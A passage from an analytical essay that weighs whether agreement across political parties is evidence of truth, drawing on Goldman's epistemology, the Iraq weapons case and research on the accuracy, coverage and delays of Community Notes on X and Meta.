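Mathematicians can repair the independence assumption by considering each set of circumstances that voters share, including the evidence, separately. But in some circumstances the evidence is misleading, so the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A later version of the theorem allows for such cases, provided voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups are still more accurate in this version, but only up to a limit. If the shared evidence points the right way 80% of the time and the wrong way otherwise,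 even an infinitely large group is right only 80% of the time.

One reason to prefer agreement across parties to a large majority within one is that members of a party tend to follow the same politicians and news outlets, so their thousandth endorsement may add almost nothing to their first. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He calls someone who fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who repeats only 40% of the guru's beliefs is still one if they are as likely to repeat a false belief as a true one.

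Goldman's condition also answers the objection that Community Notes raters can't judge independently because they all read the same text and can follow the same link. On Goldman's account, a person who hears another's reasons can still add evidence by looking for flaws in them and agreeing only after finding none. A sceptical rater therefore adds evidence if they open the link and would have rejected the note had the source not supported it. A rater who clicks "helpful" because they recognise a trusted newspaper's name adds much less.

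Some philosophers think Goldman dismisses followers too quickly. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that his principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' trust may also be some evidence in itself if they choose leaders with good records. This applies less in politics, where people often choose leaders for reasons other than accuracy.

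### What shared error does to the numbers

In the example before B hardened, joint endorsement had a ratio of 15. Suppose that in 20% of cases something leads both sides to endorse the claim whether or not it is true, and in the other 80% they behave as before. Joint endorsement then occurs for 20% + (80% × 45%) = 56% of true claims and 20% + (80% × 3%) = 22.4% of false ones. The ratio falls to 2.5, and someone who began at even odds should end at 71% instead of 94%.

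The drop is large because the original ratio depended on how rarely both sides endorsed a falsehood, and shared error raises that rate from 3% to 22.4%. In Goldman's terms, for someone who already knows that A endorsed the claim, B's agreement multiplies the odds by 10 without shared error and by about 1.8 with it. Even if shared error affected only 5% of cases, the joint ratio would fall to about 6. With 20% shared error and the hardened version of B, it would be 1.3.

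Better raters can't fully make up for errors that both sides share. If both sides endorse 20% of false claims for some common reason, joint endorsement is at most five times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, even if they endorse every true claim and make no other mistakes. The later jury theorem has the same kind of ceiling.

Goldman reports that the philosopher John Pollock proposed treating experts as independent until there is reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same third person. His objection also applies to political parties. Their supporters may watch different channels but still depend on the same government agency for a crime statistic or the same wire service for a report from abroad, and so share any errors in those sources.

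A long record of disagreement between two groups is good evidence that they lean in different directions, but little evidence of whether the same forged document would fool both. Community Notes' viewpoint factor can measure only the difference in leaning. To judge how strongly the groups' agreement supports a particular claim, a reader also has to ask where each side got its information about it.

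### When raters judge something other than truth

Jury theorems apply only when an answer is correct or incorrect by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives presidential elections as an example where the standard is ambiguous, because voters may be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Condorcet's theorem therefore can't support the definition reading, on which agreement makes an answer correct, because voters would then have no independent answer to get right or wrong.

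Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, so they may approve of one for its tone. Even if inaccurate notes are rarely helpful, these ratings are good evidence of accuracy only when notes differ mainly in accuracy. Otherwise tone has the same effect as any other shared cause of agreement. If tone leads both sides to approve in 20% of cases regardless of accuracy, the ratio again falls from 15 to 2.5. Asking raters whether the claim is accurate would reduce the problem, though some would still answer according to whether they liked the text.

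### Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, supporters of both main parties largely shared a false belief about Iraq's weapons. In February 2003, 94% of Americans thought it certain or likely that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Think Iraq Had Weapons of Mass Destruction Before War*. With so few people disagreeing, the parties could not have differed much. Even if Democrats had made up only a quarter of the sample and all of the other 6% had been Democrats, 76% of Democrats would have shared the belief.

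In October 2002, 65% of Americans said Iraq was close to having nuclear weapons, and another 14% volunteered that it already had them, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023). Pew notes that numerous investigations later found no factual basis for the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The parties did disagree about what to do. In February 2003, 83% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats, counting independents who leaned towards each party, favoured using force. The political science site Good Authority quotes Gary Jacobson's finding that Republicans who didn't believe in the weapons supported the war more than Democrats who did. Believing in the weapons was inconvenient for a Democrat who opposed the war. By the reasoning about testimony against interest, that Democrat's agreement should have been strong evidence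 that the weapons existed.

Agreement between the parties that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was not evidence that it did, because their supporters were repeating the same mistake rather than reaching independent conclusions. Almost no one in either party could inspect Iraqi sites, so they relied heavily on what officials told them, and the officials relied on the same intelligence agencies. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about the weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. According to RFE/RL (2005), the commission found that the agencies had little evidence and had interpreted it on the assumption that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing weapons.

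Opponents of the Iraq war also heard the official case for it. After Secretary of State Colin Powell presented that case to the United Nations in February 2003, 39% of Americans who opposed using force said he had clearly explained why it might be necessary. Only about half as many had said the same of Bush. Nieman Reports' *The Press and Public Misperceptions About the Iraq War* also identifies administration statements as the most obvious reason for Americans' false beliefs about the war, such as the belief that troops had found weapons after the invasion. Those beliefs remained common after the analysis accounted for political bias.

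The case was also a failure of responsiveness, since neither side's belief followed the truth about Iraq. People who usually respond to the truth can fail together when their shared evidence misleads them. But treating the case as a failure of independence points to a better remedy. Since more raters from either party would have given the same answer, the remedy is to include someone with separate access to the sites, who might have given a different one.

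The two parties' leanings were also less opposed than usual. In early 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks, 62% of Americans were worried that another attack was imminent, and 73% favoured military action to remove Saddam. Fear gave people in both parties a reason to believe the worst about him. By October, 66% believed he had helped the September 11 attackers, although Bush and his senior officials had never directly said so. Pew reports that majorities in both parties believed this falsehood too.

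The agreement about weapons also lasted through the first months of failed searches. In June 2003, Gallup found that 86% of Americans still thought it certain or likely that Iraq had possessed biological or chemical weapons before the war. But 48% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans believed the Bush administration had deliberately misled the public. Anyone who relied on cross-partisan agreement that month would have accepted the false claim about the weapons and had no answer about whether the administration had lied.

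## How accurate balanced crowds and published notes are

The Iraq case proves that both parties can be wrong together, but one case can't show how often it happens. Researchers have tried to measure how accurate politically mixed groups are by comparing their judgements with those of professional fact-checkers.

### Rating news outlets

In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two samples of Americans how familiar they were with 60 news outlets and how much they trusted them. They recruited 1,010 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 970 through the survey tool Lucid. The outlets included mainstream media, hyperpartisan websites and sites that publish blatantly false stories.

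When Democrats and Republicans were given equal weight, every mainstream outlet except one scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake outlet in both samples. The crowd's ratings also correlated at 0.90 with fact-checkers' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Democrats and Republicans agreed more about hyperpartisan sites than about mainstream outlets in a survey reported by MIT News. *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Mainstream outlets got 2.9 from Democrats and 2.3 from Republicans, while hyperpartisan sites got 1.8 from both. Fox News got 3.2 from Republicans and 2.4 from Democrats. A rule that used the less trusting party's rating would separate mainstream outlets as a group, at 2.3, from hyperpartisan sites, at 1.8. It would be much less useful for ranking reputable outlets, since Fox News, at 2.4, would score just above the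 mainstream average.

Some of the crowd's agreement with fact-checkers may come from how well known an outlet is. People distrust outlets they haven't heard of, and most people haven't heard of most fake news sites. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who didn't know an outlet, the crowd became far less effective. Rand told MIT News this was because the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning sign on this list, but it would also count against a careful new local paper.

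### Rating single articles

An outlet's reputation is also a crude guide to any one of its articles. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, therefore tested individual articles. They used 207 supplied by Facebook, which favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Each of 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk read the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles and rated each article's accuracy on seven scales. Half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched all 207 articles.

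The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different category for 8.7%. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.62 overall and 0.56 on political articles.

Larger panels matched the fact-checkers better. With eight raters who saw the publisher, the correlation between the panel's average and the fact-checkers' average was 0.58, which is not significantly below 0.62. With 22 such raters it was 0.66, which is significantly above. Panels that didn't see the publisher needed 12 raters to reach 0.57. By one measure, accuracy levelled off at about 26 raters. Given one article that the fact-checkers had judged true and one that they hadn't, a panel of that size that saw the publishers scored the true one higher 86% of the time.

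Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match the performance of fact-checkers, which is slightly generous. They compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, whereas the 0.62 benchmark compares one fact-checker with another. An average is easier to match than one person's scores because individual quirks partly cancel out. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the three would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. A panel of 22 came close to that, with a correlation of 0.66. This is still a good result for people who did no research and spent about 36 seconds on each article.

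Requiring political balance also does not seem to reduce accuracy much by this standard. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but all-Democrat panels were not significantly better than balanced ones.

However, neither study tests cross-partisan agreement directly. Both average the two parties' ratings, so an item can score fairly high when one party loves it and the other dislikes it. This makes a balanced panel more like the note intercept than the lowest-group rule. The article study also assigned articles to raters at random and asked about accuracy, while Community Notes contributors choose what to rate and say whether it is helpful. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings would apply to a system like that.

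### Rating stories on the day they appear

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result from 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories. In *A Modest Ox*, two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), explain how their design differed from the earlier one.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | From mainstream and low-quality outlets | From low-quality outlets only |
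| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What raters saw | Headline and opening lines | Full article |

Godel and colleagues found that one fact-checker's verdict matched the most common verdict among the others 72.8% of the time, and they used this rate as a benchmark. Balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge matched it 64% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

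Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the gap, because in their unpublished work people were better at judging mainstream stories than stories from low-quality sites. For Community Notes, the age of the stories may matter just as much. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes that reached Helpful status in early 2025 did so within about 15 hours of the original post. Raters, like Godel's participants, therefore often have to judge a claim before anyone has had long to investigate it. But unlike both crowds, raters have the help of a note that someone has already written, usually with a link to a source.

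### Why partisans may make good fact-checkers

Volunteers also decide which posts to check, and in the Birdwatch pilot they preferred to challenge their political opponents. Allen, Martel and Rand found in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* that contributors judged content from the other party more misleading and less helpful than content from their own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch*.

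The pattern still held in American data up to March 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that raters on each side tended to call notes helpful on the other side's posts and unhelpful on their own side's. The viewpoint factor had one sign for about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and the opposite sign for about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members.

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that partisan motives can be an advantage, even though they seem like a serious flaw. Checking a post takes effort, and most people don't care enough about accuracy alone to bother. Someone who also wants to embarrass the other party has a second reason to do it. If the two motives operate separately, their combined effect is strongest for posts that are both false and from the other side.

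Suppose that flagging a post takes a contributor 3 units of effort, and that she values exposing a falsehood at 2 and embarrassing an opponent at another 2. Neither motive alone outweighs the effort, so she flags only false posts by opponents, where the total is 4. Without the partisan motive, she would flag nothing. But if she valued embarrassing an opponent at 4, she would flag everything her opponents posted, true or false. The argument therefore depends on most partisans caring about their side, but not so much that truth stops affecting what they do.

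Martel and colleagues first tested this in a survey of 2,380 Americans in late 2022. Participants scrolled through 80 headlines and flagged any they thought were false or misleading, writing a reason each time. Twenty of the headlines were about entertainment. The other 60 were balanced between true and false, and between those that favoured Democrats and those that favoured Republicans.

Whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than whether it favoured the participant's side. The paper's regression results imply that the odds of flagging a false headline were almost five times the odds of flagging a true one, whichever side the headline favoured. The odds of flagging a headline that favoured the other side were only about 1.25 times the odds of flagging one that favoured the participant's own. This is direct evidence that partisans respond to the truth, but the setting was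 easy, because the false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, the true ones came from mainstream outlets, and participants were told to look for falsehoods.

The researchers also scored participants' political motivation by combining their dislike of the other party, the extremity of their views and their political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the less motivated half wrote 5,305, 61.5% of them on false ones. Political knowledge could explain some of this difference, but the results were similar when the researchers measured motivation only by dislike of the other party.

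They then studied the first five months of the Birdwatch pilot. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 461 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and 79.4% of the flags matched their verdict. Online workers judged which party each tweet favoured. The table shows how the flags divided, excluding flags from contributors whose politics the researchers could not infer.

| Tweet favoured | Fact-checkers said misleading | Fact-checkers said not misleading |
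|---|---|---|
| The other side | 67.1% of flags | 16.2% |
| The contributor's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Contributors clearly preferred to flag tweets that favoured the other side, which drew about five in six flags, but 81% of those flags were on misleading tweets. The more politically extreme half of contributors wrote about two-thirds of the flags on the checked tweets and were about as accurate as the rest (78.9% compared with 79.1%).

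When contributors flagged a tweet that favoured their own side, they were right only 71% of the time. If testimony against interest is more reliable, these flags should have been more accurate than flags against opponents. But they made up only a sixth of the flags. The researchers also had to infer contributors' politics from the accounts they followed, so some of these flags may have been against opponents.

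The agreement test depends on users fairly rating notes that correct their own side, which is a different skill from finding opponents' falsehoods. A later version of the work, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that politically motivated users also gave high-quality ratings and did not undermine the system's overall results. Even if these users rate notes less fairly than they write them, they supply corrections that the other party would be unlikely to write about itself.

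### Checks on the notes themselves

The 2022 evaluation by Wojcik and colleagues, often cited as evidence that bridging works, measured whether notes changed readers' minds, not whether the notes were true. They call a note "objectively informative" if it improves readers' understanding, and they counted less agreement with the tweet as an improvement, which assumes the tweet was wrong. If a note convinced readers that an accurate tweet was wrong, the note would count as a success.

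The survey also covered only 38 notes in its first main wave and 46 in its second. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes chosen by the algorithm somewhat or extremely helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. A note can therefore pass a bridging test among contributors even if many members of one party don't find it helpful.

Comparisons with professional fact-checkers come closer to measuring accuracy. MIT Sloan reported on an early sample of 57 tweets flagged in the pilot. For 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. This standard is lenient because it counts a tweet as misleading even if another fact-checker cleared it. Both this figure and the 79.4% from Martel and colleagues concern the tweets, and a contributor can correctly flag a misleading tweet but make a mistake in the note. Both figures also include notes that weren't good enough to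 publish.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between the notes the algorithm selected and expert fact-checkers' classifications. They also cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurately cited credible sources. Vaccines are a favourable topic because trials and health agencies have produced a large body of evidence to cite. The result may not carry over to claims about very recent events, such as what a candidate did the night before.

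*The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies online disinformation, reviewed fifty Helpful notes against X's own quality criteria. A note can meet criteria for clear writing and sourcing without being true. The sample is also small. If an auditor checked fifty randomly chosen notes and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Even a large audit that found very few errors would not prove that cross-partisan agreement had made the notes accurate. Suppose 79.4% of proposed notes are correct before anyone rates them, as in the pilot sample. The odds that a note is correct are already almost 4 to 1. In the earlier invented example, endorsement by both sides multiplied the odds by 15, so 98% of endorsed notes would be correct. When the two sides shared an error in 20% of cases, endorsement multiplied the odds by only 2.5, but 91% of endorsed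 notes would still be correct. An auditor who found that 91% might credit the agreement rule for accuracy that came mostly from the people who wrote the notes. To find out how much agreement adds, the auditor would also have to check a sample of notes that the rule rejected.

### Fact-checkers as the standard

Almost all of these tests use fact-checkers' judgments as the correct answers. But one reason to test answers by cross-partisan agreement was that many people, especially Republicans, don't trust fact-checkers. In both the article study and the pilot, Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did. The ratings alone can't show whether Republicans made more mistakes or the fact-checkers lean left, so readers' conclusions will depend on whether they already trust fact-checkers.

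Pennycook and Rand use fact-checkers' ratings to show that a balanced crowd is reliable. According to MIT News, they also say the crowd's agreement with fact-checkers challenges the claim that fact-checkers have strong political biases.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, use Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. They count a post as misleading when a note flagging it as misleading wins agreement across viewpoints. Their data cover 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Among notes that reached Helpful status, posts by Republicans were flagged about 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats. This is good evidence that biased fact-checkers did not create the gap. But to conclude that Republicans share more misinformation, a reader has to assume that agreement across viewpoints is a reliable sign of truth.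 If the evidence for that assumption is that the notes match fact-checkers' verdicts, the argument is circular.

Because the ratings of balanced crowds and fact-checkers have a correlation of 0.90, the two groups can't both be making large, unrelated mistakes. But they could be making the same mistakes, and an audit that compares published notes with fact-checkers' verdicts would miss those. Suppose the notes and fact-checkers are each right about 90% of claims, and each verdict is either "true" or "false". If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of claims, so the audit will understate the notes' accuracy. If they are wrong about the same claims, they will always agree, and the notes will appear to be 100% accurate.

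Notes and fact-checkers could share mistakes because they use the same sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found professional fact-checks in only 3.5% of proposed notes, so notes rarely copy fact-checkers outright. But at least 25.9% cited established news media and 8.9% cited Wikipedia, and a fact-checker researching the same claims would probably read many of the same pages. The sources do vary somewhat, since contributors in the United States tended to cite outlets that shared their political leaning (a correlation of 0.744). This variety protects against shared mistakes only if the outlets did their own reporting.

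Allen and colleagues repeated their main analysis with four journalists, whose average ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of the original three fact-checkers. The findings therefore don't depend on three individuals, but neither this result nor hiring more fact-checkers would persuade someone who distrusts journalists in general.

A more convincing audit would use a standard that both sides accepted before they saw the results, such as the full recording for a note about a misquoted speech, or a later court judgment for a note about a company's finances. Goldman's suggestion of checking track records against later events works the same way. Such an audit would leave out claims that never get a clear answer, so it would provide little evidence of how well agreement works on the disputes that are hardest to settle.

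### The mix of topics among published notes

The accuracy of published notes also depends on what they are about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status, compared with 6.9% of notes about the 2024 American presidential election. Scam notes therefore make up a larger share of published notes than of proposed ones.

This can hide a high error rate on political topics. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes about scams and 1,000 about an election. At these rates, X would publish 390 of the scam notes and 69 of the election notes. If 99% of the published scam notes and 80% of the published election notes were correct, overall precision would be 96%, even though one in five published election notes was wrong. The two accuracy figures are invented, but an auditor would need to report results for each topic separately to reveal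 a gap like this.

Allen and colleagues found that lay panels matched the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others. The difference between clear and unclear cases was larger. When all three fact-checkers agreed, large panels scored a true article above an untrue one 90% to 92% of the time. When the fact-checkers disagreed, the figure fell to between 74% and 78%. Some of that drop may reflect mistakes by the fact-checkers, since their majority verdict is a less reliable standard on articles that divide them.

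## How many correct notes the requirement leaves unpublished

Measuring coverage directly would require checking the more than one million notes that X never published. Researchers have instead counted how many notes X publishes and checked small samples by hand.

### What happened to 1.9 million notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, covers all 1.88 million notes that X had released by 1 March 2025, with 135 million ratings. In about 73% of the notes, the writer calls a post misleading. In the rest, the writer argues that a post needs no note, and X never displays those.

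Of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97% reached Helpful status and 2.81% got Not Helpful status. The other 85.22% stayed in the "needs more ratings" category. X therefore leaves about 30 notes undecided for each one it rejects.

Coverage depends on what share of the proposed notes were correct. Assuming 90% of the published notes were correct, coverage would be about 22% if half of the proposed notes were correct and about 43% if a quarter were.

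Note contributors are anonymous, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the viewpoint factor with each country's politics by studying the users whose posts received notes. They estimated these users' political positions from the members of parliament they followed, and used an expert survey of party positions to interpret the results. Then they tested whether a user's position predicted the sign of the factor for notes on that user's posts.

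The viewpoint factor usually matched the country's main political divide. Given two notes with factors of opposite sign, the political positions of the people who received them correctly predicted which note had which sign about 81% of the time on average across 13 countries, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Japan and Brazil the factor also reflected attitudes towards elites. The check is indirect, since it uses the politics of the people who received notes instead of the people who rated them. But it is good evidence that a note that fails because of a large viewpoint factor has usually divided people along their country's main political line.

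### Elections, wars and scams

The researchers compared notes about four elections with all notes from a month before each vote to a week after it. The table shows the share that reached Helpful status.

| Election | Election notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

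Election notes were published less often than notes overall in all four countries. The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between them and other notes is wider than the table shows. However, the researchers identified election notes by keywords such as "president" for the United States and "tax" for the United Kingdom, so the election column covers much of politics, not just claims about voting. Publication rates also differ between countries for reasons unrelated to elections, since French election notes were published more often than British notes in general.

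The 39% rate for American scam notes compares with 11.7% for American notes about the war between Russia and Ukraine, 6.0% for domestic politics and 5.5% for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system leaves polarising posts uncorrected by design. But political notes may also be worse than other notes. Poynter (2024) described most of the notes it looked at about the American election as "banal bickering". If election notes deserved publication half as often as other notes, a publication rate half as high would mean equal coverage of the notes that deserved it.

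The researchers suggest that notes on non-political topics may also do better because some of them pass an easier test. Most notes are about politics, so the factor mainly separates raters by their politics. Two raters with opposing politics may support the same football team, and their agreement about a note on its rival would look like agreement between opponents.

Publication rates for individual accounts are less reliable because they omit deleted posts, so an account that promptly deletes corrected posts will look as if it was never corrected. Users had deleted 33.4% of posts with Helpful notes, compared with 15.1% of other posts with notes. Among posts still online, 2.6% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes had a Helpful note, compared with 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign and 33.1% for one conspiracy account.

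### Samples of correct notes

ISD came closer to measuring coverage by reviewing the 25 most-voted-on notes about the 2024 American elections. Its analysts judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published two of the 11, or 18%. They thought the other 14 fell short, so more than half of even these prominent notes may have deserved to stay unpublished. The sample is tiny, and notes that attract the most votes are probably more contested than most.

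The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit, studied 283 misleading posts about the American election. It found that 209 had accurate notes that X wasn't showing, according to Fortune (2024). Even if the other 74 all displayed an accurate note, only 26% of posts with an accurate note would have shown one. The group called a note accurate if it agreed with independent fact-checks, cited reputable sources and explained the error, Social Media Today reported. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers will object to this standard for the same reason as to earlier audits. The group is also a prominent critic of X, which has sued it.

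A third estimate comes from American notes that cite professional fact-checks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of these reached Helpful status. The rate was higher for notes by right-leaning contributors (26.9%) than for notes by left-leaning ones (17.6%). A note can misreport the fact-check it cites, but most of these notes are probably right about the main claim, and X left nearly four in five unpublished.

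The three results suggest that X publishes roughly a fifth of correct notes on disputed American topics. Two of the results rely on fact-checkers, so they are not fully independent. All three also count notes rather than posts. X displays only one note under a post, so when three people write the same correct note, at least two stay hidden without any loss to readers.

In a simulation, researchers set the quality of each note, which avoids the dispute over who decides what is correct. Truong and colleagues found that X's algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes in their simulations. This lends some support to the evidence from real notes.

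### Samples of false posts

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, looked at false posts rather than proposed notes. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, it collected 189 posts on X that repeated claims from its database of debunked midterm stories. Only 13 (6.9%) had a note on 20 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026).

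The falsehoods without notes came from both sides. One post claimed that New York and California had banned asking voters for identification. A liberal user shared a doctored image of a pro-Trump billboard. One post that did get a note claimed that 30 San Diego voters had given mailboxes in a UPS shop as their home addresses. According to the note, these were really the addresses of homes that shared a development with the shop.

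The result shows that readers of these posts would usually have seen no correction. It doesn't measure how many correct notes the agreement requirement blocked, because the published results don't separate posts with an unpublished note from posts for which nobody wrote one. NewsGuard also didn't choose false posts at random. Its 189 posts repeat at most 27 claims, so a few popular claims could account for many of the posts without a correction.

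Deleted posts could also lower the figure. If users deleted these posts at the rates in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the share that ever had a note would be closer to 9% than 7%, so most would still have gone uncorrected.

Before NewsGuard ran this check, its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said in a 2024 Washington Post report that crowdsourcing was unlikely to work for "the increasingly tribal interpretation of news". His view doesn't change the count, but it is a reason for an independent group to choose the posts next time. An earlier NewsGuard study found notes on 32% of 250 posts with false stories about the Israel-Hamas war. It used the posts with the most engagement from one week in October 2023, so comparing it with the midterm result is a poor way to judge whether the system has become worse.

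ISD did separate notes that were proposed but not published from notes that were never proposed. It collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, which had over 111 million views in total. Five had a published note. About half of the other 45 had a proposed note that didn't qualify, and the rest had none. ISD also examined 50 posts that misidentified the man who shot at Donald Trump that July. Just over a fifth had a published note, but fewer than 15% of the others had even a proposed one, so most of the uncorrected posts about the shooter had no note for raters to agree on.

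### Why the percentages differ

These figures range from 6% to 39%, partly because they are shares of different things. The table lists figures for posts and notes across several topics.

| Source | Share with a published note or Helpful status | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 11.97% | Notes on X that call a post misleading, to March 2025 |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 17.1% | Posts on X for which at least five users requested a note |
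| ISD | 10% | 50 popular false or harmful posts about two hurricanes |
| International Business Times UK | 6.9% | 189 posts with false midterm claims |

The 11.97% rate falls to about 8.7% if the denominator is all notes, including those that argue against a correction. That is close to the 8.3% that The Decoder reported for X from another study.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that about 10% of notes reach Helpful status and that this share is falling, so an average over several years will be higher than the current rate.

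By September 2025, more than 70,000 contributors to Meta's much younger programme had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them, or about 900, across Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Çıtak, 2025). Contributors had been rating notes for only a few months, so Meta's algorithm had less evidence about who usually disagreed with whom. The lower rate therefore doesn't prove that Meta set a stricter standard. A single note can also cover many posts. Meta's *Community Notes* says the company copies notes to identical or nearly identical posts if enough contributors agree.

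Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* uses another denominator, the posts that fact-checkers reviewed around the 2024 European Parliament election. Fact-checkers tend to choose consequential claims, so this method leaves out the scam notes that raise X's overall rate.

### Why notes stay undecided

Columbia Journalism Review describes the "needs more ratings" category as a limbo for notes on which opposing raters can't agree. The category also includes notes that got too few ratings, notes that only one side rated, and poor notes that impressed neither side.

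X releases every rating, so researchers can separate some of these causes, most simply by counting the ratings on each note. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 16.9% of all notes had fewer than five, too few for the model to score them. The median was 26, so a complete lack of attention can't explain most of the undecided notes. But five ratings are only enough for the model to score a note, and many notes with ten or twenty may still need more.

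It is harder to tell whether the two sides disagree about a note or only one side has rated it. Both kinds of note can have a large viewpoint factor and a low intercept, because the model penalises intercepts more heavily than factors. The undecided notes in the study tended to have large factors, but that alone doesn't show that opponents rejected them. Researchers would have to check the individual ratings to see whether people with opposite factors had rated the note. If they hadn't, showing it to more of them might be enough to get it published. If they had and disliked it, more ratings would probably confirm the split.

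ISD's map of ratings on election notes shows many people on both sides rating the same notes in opposite ways, so the problem for those notes was disagreement rather than a lack of ratings. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that a false rumour about the vote count in Los Angeles's 2026 mayoral primary attracted fifty corrections, none of which appeared.

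Ratings can't identify the notes that deserved rejection, because both sides can give a correct note a low score. The best way to find out would be to group undecided notes by their ratings and check a random sample from each group against evidence. This would show how much coverage X could gain by recruiting raters, and how much it could gain only by relaxing the rule.

### How long notes take to appear

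A correct note can reach Helpful status too late for most of the post's viewers to see it, because posts get most of their views in the first few hours. ISD found a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its published note in the year to March 2025, and an earlier study had found 14.3 hours.

The agreement requirement causes only part of this delay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in early 2025, notes that reached Helpful status took a median of 4 hours 47 minutes from when they were written and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post. These figures exclude notes that never qualified. Subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the exact time before a note is written, but the gap suggests that most of the wait typically comes before then. Writing notes sooner could therefore save more time than rating them faster.

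Delays were longer in the hurricane sample, with a median of 46 hours, though only five posts had notes. Meta's delays aren't public, though the company confidentially told its Oversight Board the average time its American contributors took to reach consensus.

The delays and the small number of published notes worried the Oversight Board. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, issued in March 2026, the Board expresses "serious doubts" about how far notes can address misinformation linked to harm. It advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and to be cautious around elections where free media and civil society are weak. The Board relied largely on research about similar systems and did not evaluate how well Meta's notes work in the United States, so its opinion is a judgement about risk and adds no new evidence of low coverage.

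### The case for withholding notes

Defenders of the requirement accept that it leaves correct notes unpublished, but argue that wrong corrections would do more harm. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Reuters in 2024 that the high bar keeps notes effective and trusted across perspectives, and that thousands of notes about elections and politics had cleared it that year (Deccan Herald, 2024). Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* reported that he also cited research that people were 60% less likely to share posts with notes, and that notes led to 80% more deletions. Those effects show that published notes are useful, but not that notes would become useless if X published more of them.

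Withholding a note sometimes clearly prevents a mistake. In October 2025 a contributor proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a Boston protest was from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review (2025) reported that the video was current and that X never approved the note. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post he later deleted. If X had published the note under the video, the false claim would probably have reached more people and seemed more credible.

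In advising Meta on where to launch notes, the Oversight Board similarly gives more weight to the risk that notes will cause harm than to the risk that they will fail to prevent it.

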